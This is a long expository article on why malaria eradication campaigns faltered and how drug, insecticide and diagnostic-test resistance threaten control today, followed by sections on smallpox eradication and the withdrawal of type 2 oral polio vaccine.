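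Planners judged Africa south of the Sahara "not ready" and left most of it out of the campaign. According to *Malaria eradication in Mexico*, the excluded territories had 90% of the world's malaria cases and deaths. WHO's official position is that tropical Africa was never part of the campaign, but *Re-imagining the control of malaria in tropical Africa during the early years* (2015) quotes the WHO regional director for Africa calling the exclusion "temporary" in January 1957.

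WHO and its partners ran pilot projects in Africa. In the Pare and Taveta districts, on the border between Kenya and what is now Tanzania, spraying greatly reduced malaria between 1956 and 1959, but the disease returned to its old level within three years of the project's end. Baird (2019) reports in *Essential guidance on malaria elimination in its history* that by 1969, of the about 220 million Africans living in originally malarious areas, only slightly more than four million lived where the disease had gone.

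### Sri Lanka: from 17 cases to half a million

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, was among the most favourable places in the tropics for the plan. The island had one main malaria mosquito, *Anopheles culicifacies*, which rests indoors after feeding and is not very efficient at spreading the parasite. The postal service could deliver a blood sample from anywhere in the country to the central laboratory within a day. People also remembered the epidemic of 1934 and 1935, which killed about 80,000. After the government introduced DDT in the mid-1940s, cases fell from an estimated 2.8 million in 1946 to about 1,000 in 1958.

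That year, the government launched its eradication programme, skipping the preparatory phase and resuming full spraying in the dry zone, where malaria was most common. The wetter areas, where there was no sign of transmission, went straight into consolidation. In May 1960, staff tested a fifth of all infants on the island and found no parasites, which was strong evidence because an infected infant must have caught malaria recently. In 1963, Sri Lanka recorded 17 cases, 11 of them caught abroad. *From malaria control to eradication* (2017) gives the low point as 18 cases in 1966, but other histories agree on 1963 and show cases rising soon afterwards.

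In April 1963, the authorities stopped spraying everywhere except around jungle areas. Cohen and colleagues date the end of spraying to 1964, when the country formally entered consolidation. New cases appeared within months of the April decision, and teams resumed spraying in the affected areas. But the government had disbanded many of the teams, and surveillance also weakened. Richard Feachem, in UCSF's *Sri Lanka celebrates two years without malaria* (2014), blames "competing development and health priorities" when only a few cases were left.

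Complacency is only part of the explanation, because the government was also following the plan. Sri Lanka had about ten million people in 1963, so 17 cases put it almost 60 times below the stricter threshold for stopping. The threshold measured how much malaria there was, not how quickly it could return. Nájera and colleagues add that 30 years of records showed periodic epidemics. A few quiet years were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed.

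The country's recorded cases rose from 150 in 1964 to about 538,000 in 1969, about fivefold a year on average, with most of the increase at the end. *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases* (Wisden, Hewadikaram and colleagues, 2024) reports only 800 cases between July and September 1967, mainly in new farming settlements and development projects. The infection then reached a gem-mining centre and a religious centre, and people carried it from there to the rest of the malarious areas. The surveillance system had failed to react to four years of clear deterioration, while there were still few enough cases to trace.

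Far fewer people died than in the 1930s. Wisden and colleagues give 58 deaths for the whole epidemic, and *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* (Wijesundere and Ramasamy, 2017) gives five for 1969. Most patients had *Plasmodium vivax*, which is less deadly than *P. falciparum*, and free government clinics could treat them with the drug chloroquine.

Researchers disagree about whether insecticide resistance helped cause the epidemic. *Taxonomy, Bio-Ecology and Insecticide Resistance of Anopheline Vectors of Malaria* reports a belief that it contributed "in a big way". The timing is evidence against this. Wisden and colleagues report that DDT still worked against the mosquitoes in tests from 1967 and 1968, and that four centres first reported resistance at the start of 1969, when the epidemic was well under way. Cases had also begun to rise soon after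 the spraying stopped. The tests may have missed resistant mosquitoes while they were rare, but so few would probably have had little effect on transmission. Karunaweera and colleagues consider the exact cause unclear, because few documents survive and nobody preserved mosquitoes or parasites from the time.

Resistance to insecticides made it harder to bring malaria back under control. By 1974, all the island's malaria mosquitoes had some resistance to DDT. Farmers had also used DDT heavily, so mosquitoes were probably exposed to it even where nobody was spraying houses. In 1977, the malaria service replaced it with malathion, a more pungent insecticide that many householders disliked. Researchers detected resistance to malathion in 1982, but an official inquiry into the epidemic of the early 1980s blamed poor spraying more. In 1986, a fire destroyed much of the country's malathion, and thieves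 sold some of the rest for use on farms. *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño* lists 680,000 cases in 1987, more than in 1969.

Sri Lanka eliminated malaria with a more flexible programme. In the 1990s, the malaria service rotated insecticides between districts to delay resistance, and later sprayed only the places at greatest risk. From 1997, staff also sought out and tested people in high-risk groups instead of waiting for them to visit a clinic. There have been no locally transmitted cases since November 2012, and WHO certified the country malaria-free on 5 September 2016, 53 years after it counted only 17 cases. Travellers still brought in 41 cases in 2016, so the country has had to keep looking for new infections.

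### WHO's decision in 1969

By 1967, so many areas had gone back from consolidation to spraying that the World Health Assembly asked for a review of the whole strategy. The outcome was a resolution of 24 July 1969, *Re-examination of the Global Strategy of Malaria Eradication*, in which the Assembly regarded control as "a necessary and valid step towards the ultimate goal" where eradication did not yet seem feasible. Nájera and colleagues think this outcome was undoubtedly influenced by the epidemic in Sri Lanka, where WHO had sent people to learn how to fight malaria.

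The new policy was more realistic and the Assembly kept eradication as its eventual aim, but Baird calls the resolution a "white flag". In 1955, about 1.8 billion people lived with malaria, and by 1969 the disease had disappeared from areas where 700 million of them lived. Baird argues that the expectation of quick and complete eradication made even these gains look like defeat, and that WHO had no strategy ready for keeping them.

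Donors' next actions support this view. Supporters had presented eradication as a large expense that would soon end, whereas control meant paying indefinitely. UNICEF and other major agencies moved their support from malaria to general health programmes. *The Global Health System* puts foreign aid for malaria control at less than $20 million a year between 1975 and 1994. Higher oil prices in the 1970s also made insecticides more expensive.

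Programmes were also short of people who could adapt the work to local conditions. The campaign had turned malariologists from field scientists into managers, and many had left. When budgets shrank, some programmes kept spraying the areas that were already best protected, to preserve past successes, although malaria was worse elsewhere.

### India's resurgence in the 1970s

India came close to success on a much larger scale. Baird reports an estimated 75 million cases in 1947 and just under 50,000 in 1961. The United States had supplied the DDT. When that commitment ended, India could neither make nor buy enough to replace it, and in 1965 and 1966 its supply fell more than 30% short of what it needed. Cases rose into the millions in the 1970s and peaked in 1976, at 6 million according to Cohen and colleagues and 6.5 million according to Baird.

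DDT-resistant mosquitoes were already widespread in India. But according to a 1986 study cited by Cohen and colleagues, they were not a main cause of the resurgence, because DDT still partly worked and other insecticides were effective. Those insecticides generally cost more, so resistance made the shortage of money worse.

Even at the peak of the resurgence, India's malaria case count was less than a tenth of the 1947 estimate. The comparison is rough, because counts from the two periods are unlikely to be equally complete. But it suggests that India kept most of its gains, even though it had lost its chance to eliminate the disease.

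### Why malaria came back: the review by Cohen and colleagues

A review of malaria resurgences by Cohen and colleagues helps show whether Sri Lanka and India were unusual. In August 2011 they searched PubMed, Web of Knowledge, Scopus and WHO databases for articles that mentioned malaria and words such as "resurgence" or "re-emerging". After removing duplicates and adding works from reference lists, they screened 927 records and kept 208. They counted a resurgence only if control measures had reduced malaria and it then rose for more than one year or season. Two reviewers classified every cause that the original authors had suggested.

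The review found 75 resurgences. Published accounts attributed 68 of them at least partly to a weakened control programme, and only 24 to drug or insecticide resistance. The most common reason for the weakening was a lack of money or other resources, which accounted for 39 of the 68 cases according to the paper's abstract and 37 according to its main text. Complacency or poor execution played a part in 32, war or disaster in 17, and a deliberate decision to stop in 17. Some cases had several causes.

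Some programmes lost their funding because they had succeeded. In Swaziland, malaria had declined so much by the 1950s that people no longer saw it as a public health problem, and the programme's staff shrank from 36 to seven by the end of the 1960s. Epidemics with thousands of cases followed. In other places, the local government could never have paid for the work. Three rounds of spraying in the highlands of western Kenya reduced the share of people infected to 2% or less. The district had to take over the cost in 1957, but the cost was as large as the entire local health budget. The spraying ended, and malaria had risen strikingly by 1959.

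Zanzibar is the clearest example of a deliberate halt. Spraying there had reduced the share of people infected from 76% in 1957 to under 5% in 1967. President Karume then suspended the programme because he believed that Africans were "malaria-proof". By 1973, 54% of people on the main island were infected.

The numbers are less clear-cut than these examples, partly because the causes interact. In Nicaragua, mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticides DDT and dieldrin around 1960. The programme needed more expensive replacements when money was scarce, and malaria returned to its original level. An account that blames only resistance or only poverty may still be true.

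The review also depends on the judgement of the people who wrote the original reports. Cohen and colleagues suspect that authors who worked for a national programme were less likely to blame it, which would make weakened programmes look less important than they were. There may also be an opposite bias, because anyone can see that spraying has stopped, but finding resistance takes laboratory tests that a collapsing programme is unlikely to carry out.

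The review counts a resurgence only where a campaign had first reduced malaria, so it leaves out campaigns that never did so because of resistance or outdoor biting. The 24 cases therefore show how often people blamed resistance for the loss of earlier gains, but not how often it kept campaigns from reducing malaria in the first place.

A bigger gap is that a search for resurgences finds only places where malaria came back. If 100 programmes weakened and malaria returned in 68 of them, weakening would be very dangerous. If 1,000 weakened and it returned in the same 68, most places would have had no resurgence. Cohen and colleagues did not count the programmes that weakened without a resurgence, so their data cannot show how often weakening led to one.

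Feachem and colleagues counted 50 programmes that had eliminated malaria, and a later study found resurgences in only four of them: Armenia, Mauritius, South Korea and republics of the former Soviet Union. Elimination has therefore usually lasted, but the countries that achieved it were often easier cases. Nájera and colleagues observe that those on WHO's register up to 2010 had not been highly malarious to begin with, and that many had a long history of control and a working rural health service. Taiwan is an encouraging exception, because it kept malaria out despite having conditions well suited to the disease and relying on foreign donors.

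The evidence supports continued funding more strongly than it supports a low ranking for resistance. Cohen and colleagues suggest that resistance may take longer to develop than other problems, so it could become more important for programmes that secure stable funding and keep up their control measures.

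## Malaria today: parasites and mosquitoes that evade drugs, nets and tests

Malaria caused about 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, according to WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025). Africa had about 95% of both, and three-quarters of the people who died there were children under five. Worldwide, the death rate among people at risk has halved since 2000, but it has fallen only slightly since 2015. New cases rose from 59 per 1,000 people at risk in 2015 to 64 in 2024.

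Health services now rely heavily on artemisinin-based drugs, bed nets treated with pyrethroid insecticides, and rapid tests that detect a protein called HRP2. Resistance played a smaller part than weakened control programmes in the older resurgences that Cohen and colleagues reviewed. But using the same few products so widely strongly favours parasites and mosquitoes that can evade them, and each product now fails in some places.

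### Chloroquine and artemisinin

Chloroquine became a standard treatment for malaria in the late 1940s. By the 1970s, the malaria death rate among African children had fallen to nearly half its earlier level. Resistant parasites had already appeared in the late 1950s, in Colombia and on the Cambodia–Thailand border. In Africa, doctors first reported the drug failing in the late 1970s, in visitors with no immunity to malaria. Partly immune residents can recover even when a drug kills only some of the parasites, so resistance may have been spreading among them unnoticed. As resistance spread across the continent from east to west, hospital admissions and deaths rose sharply. The replacement, sulfadoxine–pyrimethamine, was failing badly in South-East Asia by the early 1980s, according to WHO.

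From 2000, WHO recommended drug combinations based on artemisinin, a compound from the sweet wormwood plant, in areas with resistance to older drugs. By 2006 it recommended them everywhere. Artemisinin kills most of the parasites quickly but soon leaves the body, and a longer-lasting partner drug kills the rest. Resistance seemed unlikely because the parasites are exposed to artemisinin so briefly. But in the mid-2000s, doctors on the Cambodia–Thailand border found that unusually many patients still had parasites in their blood on the third day of treatment.

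WHO calls this slower clearance *partial resistance*. Suppose a heavily infected patient has a trillion parasites, and artemisinin normally halves their number every three hours. After three days, about 60,000 remain, too few to find under a microscope. If the number halves only every six hours, about 244 million remain, or about 50 per microlitre of blood, enough for a skilled microscopist to find. The partner drug can still cure the patient, but it has to kill 4,000 times as many parasites. If one parasite in a million resists the partner drug, there are probably none among the 60,000 but more than 200 among the 244 million.

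Researchers track partial resistance through mutations in the parasite gene *Kelch13*. WHO lists partial resistance as confirmed in Eritrea, Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania, and suspected in Ethiopia, Namibia, Sudan and Zambia. The mutations have arisen independently several times, and in parts of Uganda more than half of the parasites have them.

The combinations still cure most patients in Africa. WHO advises countries to change a treatment if it fails in more than 10% of patients. *Drug and diagnostic resistance threatens global malaria progress*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reports that five of 66 African studies since 2019 found a failure rate above 10% for artemether–lumefantrine, one of the continent's two main combinations. WHO counts 15 of 185 studies since 2015, about the same share. Some of the worst results are doubtful because in three of the 15 studies,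 all from Burkina Faso, the smallest children received only half the intended dose.

In South-East Asia, a partner drug did fail. Failure rates were above 10% in 13 of 28 studies of dihydroartemisinin–piperaquine in WHO's Western Pacific region, and all 13 were in Cambodia, Laos or Vietnam. Cambodia switched to a different combination in 2016, and none of the region's 20 studies of that combination has found a failure rate above 10%. Between 2015 and 2024, cases of *P. falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, fell by nearly 90% in the countries around the Mekong. Governments knew from regular studies when to change drugs, and they had another drug that worked.

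Africa may have fewer alternatives, because treatment there depends on a few combinations. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) quotes a drug developer on ganaplacide–lumefantrine, the first combination without artemisinin. It would help against parasites that resist artemisinin, but lumefantrine is one of the partner drugs that WHO already considers increasingly vulnerable.

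### Pyrethroids and nets with two insecticides

A treated net keeps mosquitoes away from the sleeper and kills many of those that land on it. Nets did more than any other measure to prevent malaria in Africa between 2000 and 2015, but WHO seems to be mistaken in crediting them with a 70% reduction in cases. By its own estimates, cases per 1,000 people at risk in its African region fell by only 31% over that period. The 70% figure probably comes from a 2015 study by Samir Bhatt and colleagues, which estimated that nets accounted for 68% of the cases that control measures had prevented.

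Most of those nets contained only pyrethroids, insecticides that attack the mosquito's nerves. Of the 53 countries that reported tests for pyrethroid resistance between 2020 and 2024, 48 found resistance in at least one place. A net still works as a physical barrier when the insecticide fails, but it kills fewer mosquitoes, and holes in it reduce protection more.

Manufacturers first added piperonyl butoxide (PBO), which blocks enzymes that some resistant mosquitoes use to break down pyrethroids. Some newer nets contain a second insecticide, chlorfenapyr, which disrupts the mosquito's energy supply instead of its nerves. In a randomised trial in Tanzania, published by Jacklin Mosha and colleagues in 2022, 46% of children in villages with ordinary pyrethroid nets had malaria parasites two years after the nets were handed out, compared with 26% in villages with chlorfenapyr nets. By then, PBO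 nets did little better than ordinary ones, at 41%. Manfred Accrombessi and colleagues reported a similar benefit from chlorfenapyr nets in Benin in 2023. Children with these nets had 46% fewer bouts of malaria over two years than children with ordinary nets.

Both trials also tested nets with pyriproxyfen, which makes mosquitoes less fertile, and neither found a clear benefit over ordinary nets. Adding a second active ingredient therefore does not guarantee better protection.

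Newer nets, which contain PBO or two active ingredients, rose from 10% of the nets that manufacturers shipped to sub-Saharan Africa in 2019 to 84% in 2024. However, only 47% of people at risk there slept under any treated net in 2024, about the same as in 2015.

Resistance to chlorfenapyr may come next. Where pyrethroids kill few mosquitoes, chlorfenapyr does most of the killing alone, so pairing them delays resistance less than it would if both worked. Neonicotinoids, which malaria programmes only recently adopted for spraying houses, offer a precedent, as 12 of the 23 countries that WHO lists as monitoring resistance to them have already found it.

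### Parasites that rapid tests cannot detect

To run a rapid test, a health worker puts a drop of the patient's blood on a strip. *P. falciparum* releases a protein called HRP2 into the blood. If HRP2 is present, antibodies on the strip bind to it and a coloured line appears. The test needs no laboratory, so village clinics can use it. Since 2010, WHO has advised health workers to test patients before treating them for malaria. Manufacturers sold at least 295 million HRP2 tests in 2024.

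Some parasites have lost the gene for HRP2. HRP2 tests can sometimes still detect them through a similar protein, HRP3, but they miss parasites that lack the genes for both proteins. A health worker who relies on the test may send an infected patient home without malaria drugs, and mosquitoes can spread the parasites from that patient to other people.

Researchers first reported such parasites in 2010, in the Peruvian Amazon. Eritrea, which had introduced rapid tests in 2006, was the first African country to find them causing false results on a large scale. In 2014, its malaria programme received reports of negative tests in patients whose parasites were visible under a microscope. Officials investigated 12 health facilities and found that the tests had missed 41 of 50 *P. falciparum* infections.

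The test kits had passed every quality check. Officials ruled out poor storage and staff mistakes, and sent kits from the field to a laboratory, where they passed again. The laboratory ran a static test, using a fixed set of reference samples that contained HRP2. This could show that the kits still detected the protein, but not whether parasites in Eritrea still made it.

Berhane, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum*, confirmed that missing genes were causing the false negatives. In March 2016, they examined 50 patients at two hospitals who had *P. falciparum* visible under the microscope and had tested positive for LDH, a different parasite protein. The HRP2 test missed 21 of 26 infections at Ghindae Hospital (81%) and 10 of 24 at Massawa Hospital (42%). In all 31 missed infections, the parasites lacked the genes for HRP2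 and HRP3, while the HRP2 gene was present in all 19 infections that the test detected. The two hospitals were in a region with many reports of false negatives, so these percentages do not apply to the whole country.

Berhane and colleagues think the tests probably caused the deletions to spread by selecting for parasites without HRP2, an effect also predicted by a mathematical model they cite. Eritrean health workers used the tests almost everywhere and treated patients according to the results, which would have favored parasites the tests missed. The parasites without HRP2 were also genetically very similar, which suggests that a few successful lineages had multiplied recently. But the researchers had no older samples, so they couldn't track the change over time.

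Evidence from other countries suggests that testing only partly explains the spread of these deletions. In Peru, they became more common while clinics diagnosed malaria mainly by microscope. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* found parasites with both deletions in Ethiopia before HRP2 tests were widely used there. As with resistant bacteria, the variants existed first, and the tests could then give them an advantage.

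### Why reported cases can fall while infections rise

If a drug fails, a doctor may notice that the patient is still ill after treatment. But a test that misses an infection also keeps the case out of the statistics, because the clinic records that the patient does not have malaria.

A simplified example shows how wrong the statistics can be. Suppose 1% of a district's 10,000 infections involve parasites that the test cannot detect. Treatment shortens the detectable infections, so each leads to an average of 0.8 new ones, while the undetectable infections go untreated and each leads to 1.2.

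| Round of transmission | Infections the test detects | Infections it misses | All infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 3,244 | 249 | 3,493 |
| 10 | 1,063 | 619 | 1,682 |
| 15 | 348 | 1,541 | 1,889 |
| 20 | 114 | 3,834 | 3,948 |

For the first ten rounds, the programme is succeeding, and the official figures overstate its success only slightly. Between the tenth round and the twentieth, reported cases fall by almost another 90% while infections more than double. An official who looked only at reported cases would think malaria was close to elimination and might well cut the budget.

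In practice, somebody would probably notice the missed infections before the twentieth round. Untreated patients return, and those who become seriously ill may reach a hospital with a microscope, which is how Eritrea discovered its problem. The danger is greatest where clinics have no other way to diagnose malaria. More HRP2 tests would not help, because they would miss the same parasites.

### How common the deletions are and when to change tests

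As of 2024, researchers had reported HRP2 deletions in 42 countries with malaria. WHO pooled samples from 1996 to 2024 and found deletions in more than 15% of them in six countries: Brazil, Djibouti, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Peru. The share was 8% or less in 41 of the 51 countries with data, and another 29 countries had no data. *Widespread pfhrp2/3 deletions and HRP2-based false-negative results in southern Ethiopia* measured test failures more directly and found that HRP2 tests missed 47 of 249 infections, or about 19%.

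Some of the highest percentages are misleading because of how researchers chose the samples. One South African study found deletions in at least 95% of 19 samples, but all 19 came from infections that an HRP2 test had missed and another method had found. Another South African study found no deletions in 600 samples from two provinces.

WHO advises a country to change tests when deletions cause false negatives in more than 5% of *P. falciparum* patients. It chose that threshold because the main alternative, a test for LDH, tends to be less sensitive, so switching when deletions are rare could cause health workers to miss more infections. Below the threshold, deletions could still hide up to 50,000 infections a year in a country that tests a million infected patients. A country has to run a special survey with a second method of diagnosis to find out whether it has reached 5%.

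Eritrea withdrew its HRP2 tests in mid-2016 before it had a good replacement, so for six months clinics without microscopes treated suspected malaria without testing for it. Mihreteab, Anderson and colleagues returned in 2019 and found HRP2 deletions in 9.4% of 715 infections, from none at one health centre to 29.5% at one hospital (*Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes*, 2021).

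This is far below the percentages from 2016, but Ghindae and Massawa had so few malaria patients in 2019 that they supplied no samples. The fairest comparison is probably for the Gash Barka zone, where the share was 10.8% in 2013–2014 and 6.4% in 2019. The deletions may have become less common after the tests no longer affected which parasites survived, but differences in sampling could also explain a drop of that size. Mihreteab and colleagues concluded that HRP2 tests were still unsuitable for Eritrea.

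Tests that detect both HRP2 and LDH could solve much of the problem, because a parasite without HRP2 would still produce a positive result. According to the model that Berhane and colleagues cite, such tests would not give parasites with the deletions an advantage. Several of these tests are awaiting WHO approval. Such tests would be especially useful in the Horn of Africa, where researchers have found parasites that carry a *Kelch13* mutation linked to artemisinin resistance as well as the HRP2 and HRP3 deletions.

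### *Anopheles stephensi*, a mosquito that breeds in cities

African cities have usually had less malaria than the countryside, partly because the main local mosquitoes find fewer suitable places to breed in them. *Anopheles stephensi*, a mosquito from southern Asia and the Arabian Peninsula, breeds in water tanks and deep wells and survives the heat of the dry season, when malaria transmission normally falls. It also resists several common insecticides. Researchers first found it in Africa in 2012, in Djibouti, and by 2024 it had been found in nine African countries, most recently Niger. It reached Sri Lanka in 2016, the year WHO certified the country malaria-free.

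Djibouti recorded fewer than 30 malaria cases in 2012 and more than 70,000 in 2020. *An. stephensi* probably contributed to the rise, and infections that tests missed may have too. Mihreteab and colleagues cite a survey there that found HRP2 deletions in 86.5% of parasites.

The mosquito may already be more widespread than the map shows. Researchers had sent WHO results from only 18 sites for 2024, compared with 81 for 2023, partly because results often take a year or two to arrive. Much of the area between the Horn of Africa and West Africa has little or no data.

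### The aid cuts of 2025 and the latest results

Governments and donors spent $3.9 billion on malaria in 2024, 42% of what WHO's global strategy called for by 2025. Development aid fell by 21% between 2024 and 2025, largely because of cuts by the United States. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025), a briefing for its partners, says quick action kept most net distributions and preventive drug campaigns on track, and some American funding resumed. But countries cancelled or postponed most planned surveys. Cutting surveys saves money without an immediate rise in reported cases, but it makes problems such as HRP2 deletions harder to find.

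allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) reports that cases in southern Africa have risen over the past two years and names funding cuts and climate change as threats. Namibia had 122,612 confirmed cases and 122 deaths by early September 2026. Although Namibia is among the countries with suspected artemisinin resistance, an outside review found that its diagnosis and treatment were still strong and that mosquito control had fallen behind. Xinhua's *Malaria kills 122 in Namibia as cases top 122,000* (2026) reports that the previous spraying campaign reached only about 40% of the homes it aimed for, compared with WHO's target of 85%. The health ministry blames low household participation.

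Other countries have had much better results. In Burkina Faso, reported cases fell by 32% between 2024 and 2025, to about 7.3 million, and deaths fell from about 3,500 to just under 2,000. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) says that deaths among children under five fell by almost 60%, but its figures, from over 2,200 to about 1,300, show a fall of about 41%. Missed infections are unlikely to explain the improvement, because WHO's pooled samples put HRP2 deletions in Burkina Faso at no more than 8%.

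Malawi reported about 1.8 million cases in the first half of 2026, down from 2.4 million in the same period of 2025. Officials quoted in allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026) credit new nets and public awareness campaigns. A single year's fall can also reflect the weather or changes in how many people get tested, so it will take several more years to tell whether the decline in either country will last.

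Vaccines add protection that does not depend on artemisinin, pyrethroids or HRP2. In parts of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, where health services began giving children the RTS,S vaccine in 2019, deaths from all causes except injury fell by 13% among children of eligible age, and hospital admissions for severe malaria fell by 22%. Those results include children who missed some or all of their doses, so wider coverage could bring larger benefits. By April 2026, 25 countries were introducing malaria vaccines, aiming to protect ten million children a year, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026).

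## Smallpox and type 2 polio: what followed certified eradication

Global commissions have certified the worldwide eradication of smallpox and of two of the three types of wild poliovirus. There have been no cases of smallpox since 1980, and nobody has found wild type 2 polio spreading since 1999. In 2016, a year after wild type 2 was certified eradicated, countries stopped giving children the type 2 part of the oral vaccine. Strains descended from that vaccine have since paralysed more than 4,000 people, most of them young children.

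### Why smallpox could be eradicated

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967, when WHO stepped up a campaign that had been making slow progress, the disease still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. In October 1977, a hospital cook in Somalia named Ali Maow Maalin became the last person to catch it naturally, and he survived.

Health workers could find smallpox easily because almost everyone who caught it developed a distinctive rash, and people rarely spread it before they were visibly ill. It scarred many survivors' faces for life, so if teenagers in a village had the scars but young children did not, the disease had probably been absent for some years. Vaccination left a scar too, so workers could see who still needed it.

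The smallpox virus infected only humans, and people who recovered did not remain carriers and were almost always immune for life. One dose of vaccine gave strong protection for several years, and manufacturers could freeze-dry it so that it survived tropical heat.

Vaccination put the smallpox virus under selection pressure, as antibiotics do with bacteria, but no vaccine-resistant strain took hold. The vaccine was a live virus, vaccinia, so closely related to smallpox that the immune response to it targeted many parts of both viruses. A smallpox virus would probably have needed many changes at once to escape this immunity, much as a tuberculosis bacterium needs several mutations to survive a combination of drugs. Smallpox also mutates more slowly than viruses such as HIV and polio.

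WHO at first aimed to vaccinate 80% of the population. If one case leads to five others among unprotected people, immunity in four out of five people reduces that to one, and the number of cases stops growing. But smallpox kept spreading in some crowded areas that had reached the target. In December 1966, William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, had too little vaccine for everyone, so his team used missionaries' radios to locate cases and vaccinated the people around each one. The vaccine often works even a few days after exposure, so a quick team could protect people who had already met the patient. To prevent more than four of the five infections each case would otherwise cause, the team had to reach the patient's contacts and neighbours instead of most of the country.

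This strategy worked even in India, which reported more than 188,000 cases in 1974. Workers searched house to house for patients, and the country's last case occurred in May 1975. Some teams in South Asia vaccinated people by force.

### The proof behind the 1980 declaration

WHO required more than an absence of reports as proof that smallpox had been eradicated. A country where smallpox had recently been spreading had to go at least two years without a case, with surveillance good enough to have found one. Commissions of outside experts then checked records, visited remote areas and looked for scars on young children. Laboratories tested samples from patients with suspicious rashes. In 1978, WHO offered $1,000 to anyone who reported a genuine case.

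Two years was long enough to be convincing because each smallpox case takes two or three weeks to produce the next. A hidden chain of infection would have had to pass through at least about 35 people. Even if health workers had only a 20% chance of hearing about each case, the chance of missing all 35 would be 0.8³⁵, or about one in 2,500. In practice the chances are not independent, because a district without a clinic may miss every case, so the commissions visited such places themselves.

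The waiting period also guarded against declaring eradication too early, which could easily have happened in 1976. Ethiopia's last known case occurred that August, and for a few weeks it looked like the last in the world. Then smallpox turned up in Somalia, which recorded more than 3,000 cases in 1977. A global commission certified eradication in December 1979, two years after Maalin's illness, and the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

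### Laboratory virus and the rise of mpox

After Maalin's case, smallpox broke out again in England. In August 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, and she had last been vaccinated 12 years earlier. She died in September. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered, and the authorities stopped the outbreak by isolating and vaccinating contacts. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through an air duct, but a court later acquitted the university, and nobody has established the route.

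Laboratories around the world then destroyed their smallpox virus or handed it over. Two official collections remain, in Atlanta and in Koltsovo, Siberia. The Assembly has repeatedly put off destroying them, because some scientists want live virus to test drugs and vaccines, while others think the risk of another accident is too high. Destroying both collections would not remove the danger entirely. In 2014, staff clearing a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials from the 1950s, two of which contained live smallpox virus. Canadian researchers have also built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they bought by mail order. Several governments therefore keep emergency supplies of vaccine.

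The end of smallpox vaccination also left people more vulnerable to mpox (formerly monkeypox), a related but usually milder disease that comes from animals in Africa. Smallpox vaccine protects well against it. WHO knew of the risk and monitored mpox in the 1980s. In 1988, Paul Fine and colleagues calculated from those data that the virus could not keep spreading among people indefinitely, even without vaccination. Anne Rimoin and colleagues later found that by 2006–2007 mpox was about 20 times as common in part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo as it had been in the 1980s. In 2022 it spread around the world, mainly through sex between men, and by mid-2024 countries had confirmed more than 100,000 cases. The 1988 calculation was based on how the virus spread in African villages, so it was of little use for predicting spread through sexual networks in cities.

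Ending smallpox vaccination was still a reasonable decision. The old vaccine killed roughly one in a million first-time recipients. With more than 120 million births a year, vaccinating every child would have killed over 100 children annually to prevent a disease that no longer existed.

### Why countries withdrew the type 2 polio vaccine

Poliovirus multiplies in the gut and spreads mainly through faeces. Most infections cause no symptoms, but in a few people the virus enters the nervous system and causes permanent paralysis. Immunity to one of the three types gives little protection against the others.

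There are two kinds of polio vaccine. The oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus and produces immunity in the gut, which makes vaccinated children less likely to infect others. *Historical and current spatiotemporal patterns of wild and vaccine-derived poliovirus spread* describes it as cheaper and easier to give than the injected vaccine, which contains killed virus. The injected vaccine protects children from paralysis but does much less to stop the virus from multiplying in their gut and spreading.

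Until 2016, the standard oral vaccine contained all three types of poliovirus. Wild type 2 had by then been eradicated, but the type 2 part of the vaccine sometimes caused polio itself. According to *OPV Cessation*, a page from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the campaign, type 2 accounted for over 90% of cases in outbreaks of vaccine-derived virus. Molodecky and Sutter (2024), in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*, count 318 type 2 cases in these outbreaks between January 2010 and April 2016. The three-type vaccine also directly paralysed an estimated 200 to 400 people a year, and type 2 caused up to 38% of those cases.

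In April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the three-type vaccine with one containing only types 1 and 3. They switched within about two weeks, because vaccine virus from a country still using the old vaccine could have spread into one that had stopped.

### How weakened virus regains its power to paralyse

A vaccinated child sheds weakened virus in their faeces for several weeks. The virus makes frequent copying errors, and a few of them can undo the changes that weakened it. Variants with these errors tend to multiply better, so they gradually replace the original vaccine strain.

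Whether the virus keeps spreading depends on how many of the child's neighbours are immune. Suppose that, where nobody is immune, a child with the weakened virus infects two others on average, and a child with a fully restored virus infects six. If only 10% of people are unprotected, the averages fall to 0.2 and 0.6, so both viruses die out. If 60% are unprotected, the averages are 1.2 and 3.6, so even the weakened virus can keep spreading, which gives it time to change. According to GPEI's *Variant Polio (cVDPV) Cases* (2024), a circulating vaccine virus takes 12 to 18 months to regain its power to paralyse, though Molodecky and Sutter note that the changes that weaken the virus can disappear within weeks in a single vaccinated child.

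These outbreaks are much harder to detect than smallpox because type 2 virus paralyses only about one in 2,000 of the people it infects. An outbreak that infects 1,000 people has about a 61% chance of paralysing nobody. Health workers also test sewage for the virus. Laboratories can estimate how long a virus has been spreading because about 1% of one stretch of its genetic code changes each year.

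Children born after the withdrawal no longer received live type 2 vaccine, so by April 2020 almost no child under four had gut immunity to type 2 unless an outbreak or emergency campaign had reached them. Older children's gut immunity also faded. Every country that used the oral vaccine was supposed to add at least one injected dose, but manufacturers could not supply enough. *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* reports that all high-risk countries had introduced the injection before the withdrawal, so the shortage mainly delayed it elsewhere. Many children in high-risk countries still missed the dose because routine vaccination did not reach them.

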